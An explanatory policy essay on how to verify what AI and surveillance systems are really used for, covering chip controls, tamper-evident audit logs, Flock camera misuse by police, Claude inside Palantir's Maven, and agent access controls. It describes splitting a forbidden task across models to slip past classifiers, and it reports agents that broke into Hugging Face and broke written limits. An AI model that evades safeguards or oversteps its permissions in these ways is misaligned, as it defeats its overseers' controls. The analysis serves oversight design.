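Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume someone guards the building against secret transmitters, and they leave the search for hidden data centres to others.

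They also don't show whether the declared work is permitted. The device would provide evidence that the declarations are complete and true, but a separate procedure would be needed to check them against the rules. If the operator declares "answers from the approved triage model to customers' requests", the insurer's requests fit that description and pass every check. A stricter rule could require each declaration to name the customer and the reason for the request, but the verifier would then be checking labels that the operator wrote.

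### Backdoors, lost sales and old chips

Nvidia opposed such measures with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A function that can report on a chip or stop it is also a target for hackers, and a flaw in millions of identical chips would be hard to repair. In response, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, cites a clause saying the law doesn't require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geographical lock.

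This answer works for location checks, which only need a chip to sign a number, but not for FlexHEG, whose guarantee processor would stop a chip that missed an update. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the circuit that destroys keys separate, so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and publishing the whole design for inspection. But whoever signs the updates could still shut down the chips by withholding an update. Baker and colleagues recommend that enforcement require several parties' approval, which reduces the danger of abuse but also makes it easier for one party to block a justified penalty.

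Surveillance is less of a concern when a check only locates a chip to within 20 miles. The concern grows as checks come closer to verifying purpose, because the verifier needs to know more about the programs, the customers and eventually the questions those customers ask. Baker and colleagues want to verify only very large operations, partly to protect everyone else's privacy, so hospitals and insurers would be exempt.

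Some industry groups worry that tracking will drive foreign customers to Chinese chips. CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking will increase sales, since officials who can't tell where chips go have to choose between broad export bans and widespread smuggling. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that checks on use could replace bans on whole countries. The argument is plausible for governments that mainly want to buy chips, but China is likely to disagree. In July, Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and its two accompanying bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

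Distrust is harder to overcome in a treaty than in a sale, because neither China nor the United States would readily believe a report signed by the other's chips. Publishing a chip's design helps only if both sides can also confirm that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can confirm this against a highly capable adversary. Their use of optical splitters is the most convincing response so far, because it removes the need for a chip that both sides trust.

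Chips already in use are another gap, because security features added to future products don't protect those sold over the past few years. Baker and colleagues think some insecure chips may have to be replaced. Software such as Fleet Intelligence and devices outside the chip can cover many of the older ones if the owner cooperates. For smuggled chips, which have no cooperative owner, Scher and Thiergart would track each chip from the factory, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

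None of these measures covers small models. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEG could govern only the most advanced AI, which needs large numbers of special chips. Governments are not going to count ordinary office computers, and one of those may be enough to run a program that turns a medical history into a single score.

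## Do audit logs reveal use for other purposes?

An audit log records who used a system, when, how and for what stated reason. It requires no special hardware, so it can cover the small models that chip controls miss. A hospital can log every run of its triage model, and many police forces in the United States already log every search of their licence plate cameras.

A log is most useful when an auditor can compare its entries with other records. For a triage model, each entry should include the user's account, the time, the workstation, the patient, the hash of the model and the score. The auditor can then check the patient against the list of admissions and the user against the staff rota. This would reveal, for example, a score for someone who never came to the emergency department.

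### Making edits detectable

The hospital keeps its own log, so an employee who sold scores to an insurer might try to alter it. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. Whenever the software adds an entry, it hashes the entry together with the previous hash. The chain below has three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings.

| Entry | Contents | Hash |
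|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, nurse A, patient 301, score 8 | H(entry 1) = a41c |
| 2 | 09:20, clerk B, person 977, score 6 | H(entry 2 ‖ a41c) = 7be0 |
| 3 | 09:31, nurse A, patient 302, score 3 | H(entry 3 ‖ 7be0) = 19d5 |

Suppose person 977 is an insurance applicant, and the clerk later changes the number to a real patient's. Entry 2 now has a different hash, say c350, which doesn't match the stored 7be0. The clerk can replace 7be0 and recalculate every later hash to make the chain consistent again, but the chain will no longer end in 19d5. If the hospital sent 19d5 to a regulator that morning, the regulator can detect the forgery. This protection depends on regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, and it doesn't cover entries added since the last hash was sent.

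A Merkle tree makes single entries easier to check. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. The regulator stores the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of about a million entries, the hospital supplies the entry and 20 hashes, one from each level below the root, and the regulator recalculates the root from them. With a simple chain, the regulator would also need every later entry, including other patients' records.

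### Integrity, completeness and truth

Hash chains and Merkle trees make changes to log entries detectable, but they don't show that every use has an entry. If the clerk runs a copy of the model on a laptop, that use can go unlogged and the chain will still verify. On a single machine, attestation can help by showing that the approved program was running, if that program withholds each score until it has written the log entry.

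An entry can also be false even if no one has altered it. Software can record the time and the account automatically, but a person has to supply the reason. If the clerk types "emergency patient" for an insurance applicant, the hash chain can reveal later changes to the entry but not that the reason was false from the start.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for the high-risk uses on its Annex III list from December 2027, mainly for safety. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the operator to do the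 same, and to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the triage model runs on the hospital's own servers, the hospital keeps the record of its own conduct. None of the three articles mentions hash chains or any other protection against editing.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not include the reason for the search, or the input if there was no match, so an officer who searched unsuccessfully for a former partner's face might leave only the time and the name of the database.

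Article 26 sets stricter rules for police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They must document each use in the police file and, with some exceptions, request approval from a court or a comparable authority within 48 hours. This approval is better evidence of purpose than a typed reason because someone other than the user has examined the case.

### Checking a log with gaps

Nobody can read millions of entries, so researchers have written programs that compare a log with a formal version of the rules. Real logs are incomplete, which makes this difficult. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat each statement as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm settles what it can and returns a shorter rule that contains only the open questions:

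reduce(L, φ) = φ′

L is the log, φ is the rule, and φ′ is what is left of the rule to check. When the log grows, the program checks φ′ against the new entries.

One of their examples is a rule for medical records. A hospital may send a patient's health information to someone only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already agreed. Suppose the hospital sent Alice's medical history to Dr Brown with the label "second opinion". The program would proceed roughly as follows:

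1. The message's tags show that it contains Alice's health information, so the rule applies.
2. Staff records show that Brown is Alice's doctor, so the program removes that condition.
3. The log contains no consent from Alice, but the consent records may be incomplete, so her consent is unknown.
4. The program can't decide whether a second opinion counts as treatment.

The remaining rule is "a second opinion is a kind of treatment, or Alice agreed", and a person has to decide whether it holds. If Brown were not Alice's doctor, only the question of consent would remain. If the consent records were also known to be complete, the program would report a violation without checking the purpose.

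Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the shorter rule gives the same result as the original however the log continues, and that the shorter rule contains no question that could already be settled from the log. They examined the 84 clauses on sending records in HIPAA, the US health privacy rule. They estimate that the algorithm could settle every question in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the questions in another 24. In the other 43, people would have to settle more than a fifth of the questions.

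The program doesn't check whether the purpose label is true. The auditor would need other evidence for that, such as Tschantz and colleagues' comparison of actions with plans.

### Flock Safety's search log

Flock Safety supplies American police with cameras that photograph every passing car. AI software reads the licence plates and can also find a car by its appearance, for example a white minivan with bumper stickers. The Washington Post investigated the network in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also published, as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The company told the Post it had more than 120,000 cameras, 20 billion scans a month and 140,000 active users. Police don't need a warrant to search the data, but their contracts limit the system to "bona fide investigations" of crime, which is in effect its declared purpose.

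Flock gives each agency two monthly reports, one on searches by the agency's own staff and one on outsiders' searches of the agency's cameras (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, 2025). At the time of the study, both listed the user, the organisation, the time, the number of cameras, the plate, the stated reason and any case number, but not what the search found.

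UWCHR found that the reports of at least ten police departments in Washington state included searches by the US Border Patrol that the departments had not explicitly authorised. Some of the agents gave the reason as "investigation", but the log still showed their organisation's name.

Some police departments never looked at these entries. The city of Sedro-Woolley told UWCHR that it had never run either report. Five other cities refused to release their reports on outsiders' searches, arguing that the reports were not public records because their own agencies had not reviewed them.

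### An abortion and a case number

In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman. The reason in the log was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, and Flock said police were looking for her as a missing person.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then obtained the sheriff's records. They showed two searches with the same reason, the first of 17,684 cameras and the second of 83,345. Both listed the case number of a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus". Deputies had also asked prosecutors about charging the woman and learned that state law didn't allow it. The case number connected the log to a file that a different officer had written. Without that file, the public would have had only the sheriff's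 explanation of the typed reason.

The case also shows that organisations sharing a system may disagree about its purpose. A death investigation could count as a genuine investigation in Texas, but the search included cameras in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects access to abortion. The owners of those cameras learned of the search from the log only after it had happened.

### Uses that police recorded openly

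Police also use the cameras for matters far less serious than the crimes that Flock and police forces cite when promoting them. In May 2026, EFF reported that the school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether families lived in the school district. They were over half of the force's searches between January 2025 and March 2026, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks. The district defended them as a way to prevent residency fraud. Officers at 26 agencies had run searches over noise complaints, and several agencies had checked job applicants. In a larger set of 12 million searches by 3,900 agencies, EFF found hundreds connected with political protests. It also found hundreds that used the word "roma" or ethnic slurs, often without mentioning a crime.

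EFF could count these searches because the officers had described them openly, presumably thinking such uses were acceptable. Even an honest entry can be misleading, as police in Davidson, North Carolina, suggested when they said that "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words for a search about a possible breach of a protective order. When EFF asked police in Delhi Township, Ohio, about 35 searches related to students, the department defended them but promised to change how officers document such searches. The change might make the log clearer or make similar searches harder for outsiders to recognise.

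Many other entries contain no usable reason. *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026) summarises an EFF investigation that found dozens of entries such as "LMAO" and "IDK", and thousands such as "investigation" and "test". An officer in Oklahoma typed "ghjhghjg" as the reason for searching more than 83,000 cameras. The departments that EFF contacted had meaningfully disciplined few, if any, of these officers.

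### Officers who tracked people they knew

By early August 2026, the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing licence plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, a former partner's new partner or women they wanted to meet. One officer, a police chief in Georgia, had looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times. His searches for her car spanned about 13 months, and many took place between midnight and 4 a.m. If Flock had kept its log for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, the log would have covered less than half of those 13 months.

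A log can expose a stalker even if he gives a false reason for every search. According to a criminal complaint, an officer in Wisconsin labelled searches for a woman he was seeing as "welfare" checks. Hundreds of searches for the same licence plate from one account look suspicious whatever the label, but a single search would not leave that pattern.

The account name isn't always reliable either. One of five Indianapolis officers charged in September told investigators he had used a colleague's login, according to a Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). He had searched for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times. Croft (2026) reports in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* that a former employee of a Georgia sheriff's office allegedly searched its system more than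 60 times after leaving. Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects released search logs and is highly critical of the company, says some Flock employees had accounts with the police department in Dunwoody, Georgia, and that other agencies' logs listed these employees' searches as Dunwoody's.

### How Flock changed the search form and the log

Flock has changed its software repeatedly since the Texas search became public. It described some of the earlier changes in an email to police in California (Flock Safety, 2026), and its chief executive announced the latest in August (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*).

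| Date | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | In some states, the software blocks searches if the reason contains certain words about immigration or reproductive health care | An officer can type a vague reason |
| July 2025 | Agencies can choose to require a case number | An officer can reuse a genuine number |
| December 2025 | Officers in California must choose an offence from a menu | An officer can choose a false one |
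| December 2025 | Reports on outsiders' searches omit the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description and the typed reason | Camera owners can't see who searched for whom |
| April 2026 | An optional tool, Audit Assistance, flags unusual searches | Each agency reviews its own staff |
| By the end of 2026 | Audit Assistance and case numbers become compulsory, and the software suspends users whose searches look abnormal | Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, though the software flags this for review |

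#### Blocked words and menus

Blocking certain words mostly stops officers who describe a forbidden search honestly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) says officers quickly learned that the software accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. van Pelt (2025) adds in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock doesn't log the searches it blocks. If so, an officer can enter "abortion", then try again with "investigation", and the auditor sees only the second attempt. Flock should log both, because a rejected reason followed by an accepted one would be strong evidence of what the officer wanted.

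Making officers choose an offence from a menu prevents joke answers and makes searches easier to count, but it also removes revealing details. An officer limited to a menu could not have typed "had an abortion". The options can also be very broad. Van Pelt's *Disproportionate by Default* found that police in Texas often chose "Traffic Infraction - Criminal Justice Purpose", and that one sheriff's office used the system for welfare checks, which don't involve a crime.

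#### Names and plates removed from shared reports

In June 2025, Langley promised that Flock would permanently keep every search, and the reason for it, in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras were searched. Six months later, Flock removed most of the identifying details from the reports on outsiders' searches. It said this would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". The concern is reasonable, since a suspect who can look up a plate in a published log may learn that police are searching for it. But some women looked up their own plates in published logs and discovered that officers were stalking them.

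Flock could hide these details and still let an inspector verify them later. The software could combine each name or plate with a long random number, hash the result, and put only the hash in the shared report. A court or inspector could then obtain the original name or plate and the random number from Flock and check that they produce the same hash. There are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, so without the random number, a computer could hash them all and identify the plate.

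This would protect the log's integrity, but camera owners still couldn't notice that one officer had searched for the same car 600 times without a consistent code for each officer and each plate. Flock used to include such codes for officers in its public logs, but according to van Pelt, it removed them after Have I Been Flocked matched some of them to names.

#### Automatic flags and the August rules

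Audit Assistance looks for patterns in searches instead of relying on stated reasons. For example, it flags users who repeatedly search for the same vehicle or who search while off duty. Kantra (2026) notes that it can also flag an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers, which makes reusing genuine case numbers riskier. Flock doesn't publish the exact criteria because they could help officers avoid detection.

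The changes announced in August also let a city limit outsiders' searches to certain offences, for example by allowing searches about car theft but not immigration enforcement. This has the same weakness as the menu, because an officer could lie about the offence. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* found it unclear what would prevent that.

Flock also reduced the default period for keeping plate data from 30 days to seven. This limits the harm even when an officer lies, because the officer can see only a week of someone's movements. But existing customers keep their current periods, and agencies can still choose longer ones.

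### Whether the logs caught the abusers

Langley argues that the scandal shows that the logs work. "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*. Some cases support him. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August after Audit Assistance flagged possible misuse, and the sheriff of Bibb County credited the same tool with exposing three former deputies.

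In most cases, though, somebody was suspicious before anyone examined the log. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, lists dozens of cases in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. It found that most came to light after victims complained, and only a few began with internal investigations. At least three began when journalists noticed odd patterns in released logs. The logs then provided detailed evidence.

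Critics say that vague and false reasons still pass. EFF points out that an officer can attach a genuine case number to an unrelated search, and that Flock relies on local agencies to review what its software flags. The objection that bad reasons pass is convincing against keyword blocks, menus and case numbers, but weaker against Audit Assistance, which can flag repeated searches even when every reason looks proper.

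The reviewers are a weak point of Audit Assistance. In some towns, the police chief is the administrator who receives the flags, and several chiefs are among the accused. The Institute for Justice says reviews are also ineffective when the responsible staff are overworked, as it found in its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia. Until recently, Indianapolis did not regularly audit its officers' searches.

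Strict rules don't guarantee a reliable log either. Austin, Texas, had one of the most restrictive plate reader programmes in the country, but EFF reports that the city's own audit found systematic failures to follow the rules. The city later dropped its contract with Flock.

### How common misuse is

The Post's count rose from at least 50 accused officers in early August 2026 to at least 100 police employees in late September. More agencies were examining their logs, and more journalists and victims knew what to look for, so the rise almost certainly does not mean that misuse doubled in seven weeks. Tech Times UK's *Flock AI Scandal Explodes as Five More Cops Face Criminal Charges* (2026) cites an Institute for Justice count of at least 244 cases, which covers a wider range of abuse and all makes of plate reader.

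Flock says officers who misuse the system are a small share of its users. Dividing 100 accused employees by 140,000 active users gives about 1 in 1,400, but this is only a rough lower bound. The accusations cover several years, include some involving competitors' systems, and leave out anyone who wasn't caught. The ACLU says the public can't tell whether Flock's tools catch 95% of violators or 5%. With 100 caught, there would be about 105 violators at the first rate and 2,000, or about 1 in 70 users, at the second.

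The stated reasons don't show how often the cameras are used for other purposes either. More than half of the Buford school police's searches were residency checks, but that force used the cameras for this purpose far more often than any other force did, and it labelled its searches openly. Another force might have recorded the same searches as "investigation".

An independent auditor could estimate the rate by choosing 1,000 searches at random and asking each agency for the case file that explains why an officer needed to find that car. If the agencies couldn't explain 20 of them, the share of unexplained searches across the network would probably be between 1% and 3%. The auditor would have to check the plate against the file, because a genuine case number could belong to an unrelated case. The reports that camera owners receive about outsiders' searches no longer include the plate, so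 the auditor would have to get it from Flock or the agency that ran the search.

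## What happens when the system is built into a larger one?

Flock's search log covers a single product, so an auditor at least knows whose records to ask for. Many AI models are built into another company's software, which may run on a third company's servers and combine several models. Suppose a hospital connects its triage model to a program that plans beds, and that program passes the model's urgency scores to the billing office. The model still only scores urgency, as its provider promised, but the hospital now uses those scores to send bills.

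A guarantee about a component need not hold for the whole system. The provider can vouch for the model, but the surrounding software and the people who read the model's output determine its purpose. Palantir, a data analytics company, builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. Claude's role in Maven shows how little a guarantee about a model can reveal about the purpose it serves.

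### One request inside Maven

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a program that puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Language models answer typed questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects them to the rest of Maven, which used Claude for its first years with language models.

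The following request is invented, but it uses functions that CSIS describes:

1. An analyst asks Maven which buildings in a compound the enemy still uses.
2. Palantir's software finds six intelligence reports about the compound and puts them into a prompt.
3. Claude, running on a classified server, returns a summary of the reports.
4. The software attaches the summary to the buildings on the map, and a different program ranks the aircraft that could reach them.
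5. An officer, who may never see the prompt, decides whether to order a strike.

Claude's part in this is to summarize six documents. It would produce the same summary for someone planning an evacuation or writing a history of the war. A test showing that Claude refuses to choose targets would be accurate but irrelevant, because nobody in the chain asks it to choose one.

| Party | What it can observe | What it could certify to a verifier |
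|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Prompts and answers on its own servers; neither on a classified network | Which model it delivered, and how that model performed in tests |
| Cloud host | Which machines ran, and for how long | That a certain program and model ran, if the machines have secure enclaves |
| Integrator (Palantir) | How its software builds each prompt, which model answers and where the answer goes, if the customer lets it read the records | The path of a request through its software |
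| Operator (a military command) | Orders, staff duties and the results of strikes | Which use it authorised, and who approved each strike |
| End user (the analyst or officer) | The question, the answer and the reason for asking | A personal statement, which no technical check can confirm |

Parties further down the table know more about the purpose but are mostly less independent of the operator. The integrator is best placed to check the purpose, since its software handles both the prompt and the answer's destination. But even Palantir doesn't design every use. One of Maven's tools lets users build new functions on top of a language model without writing code, and CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. A unit could create a use that neither Anthropic nor Palantir had planned, under the companies' existing contracts.

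### The war in Iran and the school in Minab

The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The agencies had six months to comply, and the military kept using Claude. In the first 24 hours of the war, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

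Pentagon officials said Claude condensed long reports for analysts, organised logistics data and identified supply gaps, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. McNamee, in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, cites Washington Post sources who described Maven, with Claude inside it, as providing real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority. These descriptions can both be correct, because the officials described the component and the Post's sources described the system that used its output.

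On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know Claude's role in the strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said in that interview that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

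Those two statements are in tension. Whether a human makes the final decision depends on Maven and the officers who use it, and Anthropic can't observe either. Amodei presumably relied on what the Pentagon or Palantir had told his company about how Maven works. He may well be right, but the Pentagon and Palantir are the parties a verifier would want to check.

A person can also keep making a decision but spend much less time on it. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that carrying out 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks of planning, and that one person can now do the planning in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, planning time fell from four hours per strike to about 14 seconds. Sankar was talking only about planning, and other people may review each strike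 afterwards. Still, a verifier who confirmed that a person had approved every strike would also need to know how long that person had spent on each one.

Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven contributed to the strike on the school. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a Developpez.com article summarising Bloomberg's report on the findings, puts the number of children killed at 123. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Sankar denies that AI picks the targets and describes targeting as a process.

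Palantir's defence may be correct without resolving the main problem. Suppose an old report lists a building as a barracks, a language model summarises the report accurately, and the map software attaches the summary to the right building. Every supplier can truthfully say that its part worked. The error is in the combination, and only someone who can see the whole chain can find it. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude handled any material about the school.

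### Had Claude left Maven?

Verifying whether Maven still uses Claude should be much easier than verifying what Maven uses it for, because the first requires knowing only which model is running. But outsiders have had to work out even that from interviews.

Soon after the ban, the Washington Post's sources said the military would keep Claude in Maven until a replacement was ready. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. He cited department-wide guidance, so the two accounts are consistent only if that guidance gave other Maven users time to switch. After several of Anthropic's competitors had reached agreements for classified networks, CSIS still described Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions and found it unclear which model would come next.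 On 10 June, Stan described Maven as a platform that runs Claude.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said the military had completed about 90% of its overall move away from Anthropic and would finish the rest by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Sankar said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" and that this had not affected operations.

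Michael and Sankar were both in a position to know whether Claude had left Maven, and the government wanted it removed, so they are probably right that it has left. But both also had reasons to describe the change as quick and easy. Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court, and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models. An outsider can't tell from their statements whether Claude left in April or in July, which matters for knowing which operations it took part in.

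Anthropic was hardly better placed, because it can't see or shut down a model that the military already has. Its sales records wouldn't settle the question either. *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir still works with the company, so a payment from Palantir could relate to a civilian customer. If Anthropic had delivered encrypted weights that open only with a key it renews every month, its records would show when the last key expired. But the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept such a key from a supplier it accuses of wanting a veto over operations.

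A model's output can remain in a larger system after the model is removed. CSIS considers it possible, though unconfirmed, that the government has used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write or test parts of Maven. Any such code would keep running after every copy of Claude was removed, and any summary an analyst had already saved in a target's file would still be there.

### Harmless pieces of a forbidden task

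The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Sankar, people who build applications choose which model to use. A single application could therefore have Google's model translate an intercepted message and OpenAI's model summarise it, then have Nemotron, running on the Pentagon's own machines, compare the summary with a list of names. Google and OpenAI would each handle one ordinary office task, and Nvidia would see nothing. Even if OpenAI's classifiers scan everything sent to its model, they can't scan the steps that go elsewhere.

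An engineer might divide the work this way because each model is best at a different job. Someone can also do it to evade safeguards, and researchers have shown that this works. In their experiments, a weak model with few safeguards broke a forbidden task into parts. It sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong, well-guarded model, did the openly harmful parts itself and assembled the results. The combination succeeded far more often than either model alone, because the strong model would have refused the whole task and the weak one was not capable of it.

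An insurer could use the same trick on a provider that forbids underwriting. It could ask one company's model to translate an applicant's medical notes, another's to list the diagnoses, and a third model to supply published survival rates for each diagnosis. The insurer's own spreadsheet would then calculate the premium, so no provider would receive a request that mentions insurance.

Checking each request separately is almost useless when a user splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of complete requests to price an applicant and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests. If an insurer splits the work into ten pieces that each look innocent, the chance that the classifier flags at least one is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Making the classifier stricter doesn't help, because it would flag requests from honest translators and medical students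 as often as the insurer's.

Looking at all the requests from an account can reveal the pattern, but only if the insurer uses a single provider. Providers could compare records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the fake posts in Kenya. But if they did so routinely, several companies rather than one could see an applicant's medical notes.

Splitting a task has limits. Somebody has to know how to divide it, and some tasks contain a step that looks suspicious in any context, such as making a particular virus more infectious. A provider can concentrate its checks on those steps. Pricing insurance has no such step. For an ordinary change of purpose, the natural place to check is the integrator's software, where the pieces come together, although an insurer may write that software itself.

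### Agents that choose their own steps

In the invented Maven request, an engineer decided in advance what the software would do with the analyst's question, whereas an agent makes such decisions while it works. If a hospital asks an agent to prepare tomorrow's admissions, the agent may notice that some medical histories are missing, discover that it can open the insurance claims database, and fill the gaps from there. The instruction in the log would look proper, even though nobody told the agent to use claims data for triage.

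Agents sometimes depart much further from their purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no operator had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

Written limits are weak protection here, since every agent in the *ScopeBench* tests broke them in some runs. Researchers and engineers have therefore proposed controls that don't depend on the agent following instructions.

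#### Identifiers

An agent identifier would work roughly like a number plate. Each running agent would carry a signed record of the model it uses, the organisation that operates it and perhaps the person who gave it the task. A website or database could require and log the record before answering a request. If an agent starts other agents, their records would point back to it. An investigator could then trace a strange request to a responsible organisation, even if it passed through several companies.

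The identifier shows who is responsible, which is only a proxy for purpose. An insurer's agent could identify itself honestly at every step and still use each answer to set a premium. Services would also have to refuse agents without identifiers, because otherwise anyone with something to hide would omit the identifier.

#### Credentials for one task

Many programs log in with a password or key that opens all the data available to the account. A delegated credential can be far narrower. For example, the hospital's records system could issue the triage agent a token that lets it read one patient's history for 15 minutes. If the agent misbehaved, it could misuse only that history rather than the thousands it could open with a doctor's password.

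When the agent passes part of the job to a helper, the permission should shrink or stay the same, and never grow. A design known as macaroons ensures this with a keyed hash, which is a hash that nobody can compute without a secret. Write M(k, x) for the keyed hash of text x with secret k. The records system knows k and computes:

- s₀ = M(k, "triage agent 7")
- s₁ = M(s₀, "patient 301 only")
- s₂ = M(s₁, "laboratory results only, until 09:30")

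The triage agent receives s₁ and the first two texts. It adds the third restriction, computes s₂ and gives its helper s₂ and all three texts. The records system can recompute the chain from k and check that it ends in s₂. The helper can add a fourth restriction in the same way, but it can't remove "patient 301 only" because it would need s₀, which nobody can feasibly calculate from s₂. However many helpers follow, each can add restrictions but can't remove the ones it received, and the triage agent doesn't have to ask the records system for each new token.

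Tokens of this kind also give a verifier better evidence than a typed reason does, if the system ties them to something the user doesn't control. A police force could issue a token for a number-plate search only while a theft report for that plate is open. This would have blocked the officer's search for his former girlfriend's car after the report had closed, but not his search while it was open.

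These controls govern access, so they don't limit what an agent does with data it was allowed to read. If one agent may read names and patient numbers and another may read patient numbers and diagnoses, together they can match names to diagnoses without either exceeding its permissions. Narrow tokens are also inconvenient. Requesting a new one every few minutes slows an agent down, so its operator will be tempted to issue a broad one that lasts all year.

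### When a new purpose makes the operator a provider

EU lawmakers anticipated that systems would change hands and purposes. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an operator or anyone else in the supply chain becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
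- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third situation covers an employer that buys an ordinary writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants. From December 2027, when the rules for such uses begin to apply, the employer would have to assess, document and register the system as if it had built it. The original provider would no longer count as the system's provider, but it would have to give the employer the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

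The insurer with the triage model is a harder case. Emergency triage is already a high-risk use, so the third situation doesn't apply. If the insurer retrains the model on claims, it has probably made a substantial modification, which the Act defines to include unplanned changes that alter a system's assessed purpose. If it runs the model unchanged, lawyers could dispute whether it has modified anything. It would still be breaking the duty to follow the provider's instructions for use, but it might avoid the heavier duties of a provider.

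Article 25 also requires companies that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give its provider the information it needs, with an exception for many free and open-source components. The Act contains no matching general duty to tell the maker of a model what the finished system is for. In the Maven chain, a rule like Article 25 would have helped Palantir understand Claude without telling Anthropic anything about Maven. The Act would not have applied there anyway, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption also covers such systems when NATO allies in the EU use them, and some of those countries may be among the allied users of Maven that CSIS mentions.

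A regulator would learn of a changed purpose mainly from the company that changed it. A new provider has to enter its system in an EU database, and an insurer that uses AI to price life or health cover has to assess the effects on people's rights and send the authority its results. An insurer that follows these rules gives the regulator a clear record, but one that ignores them is missing from the database, just like a company that doesn't use AI.

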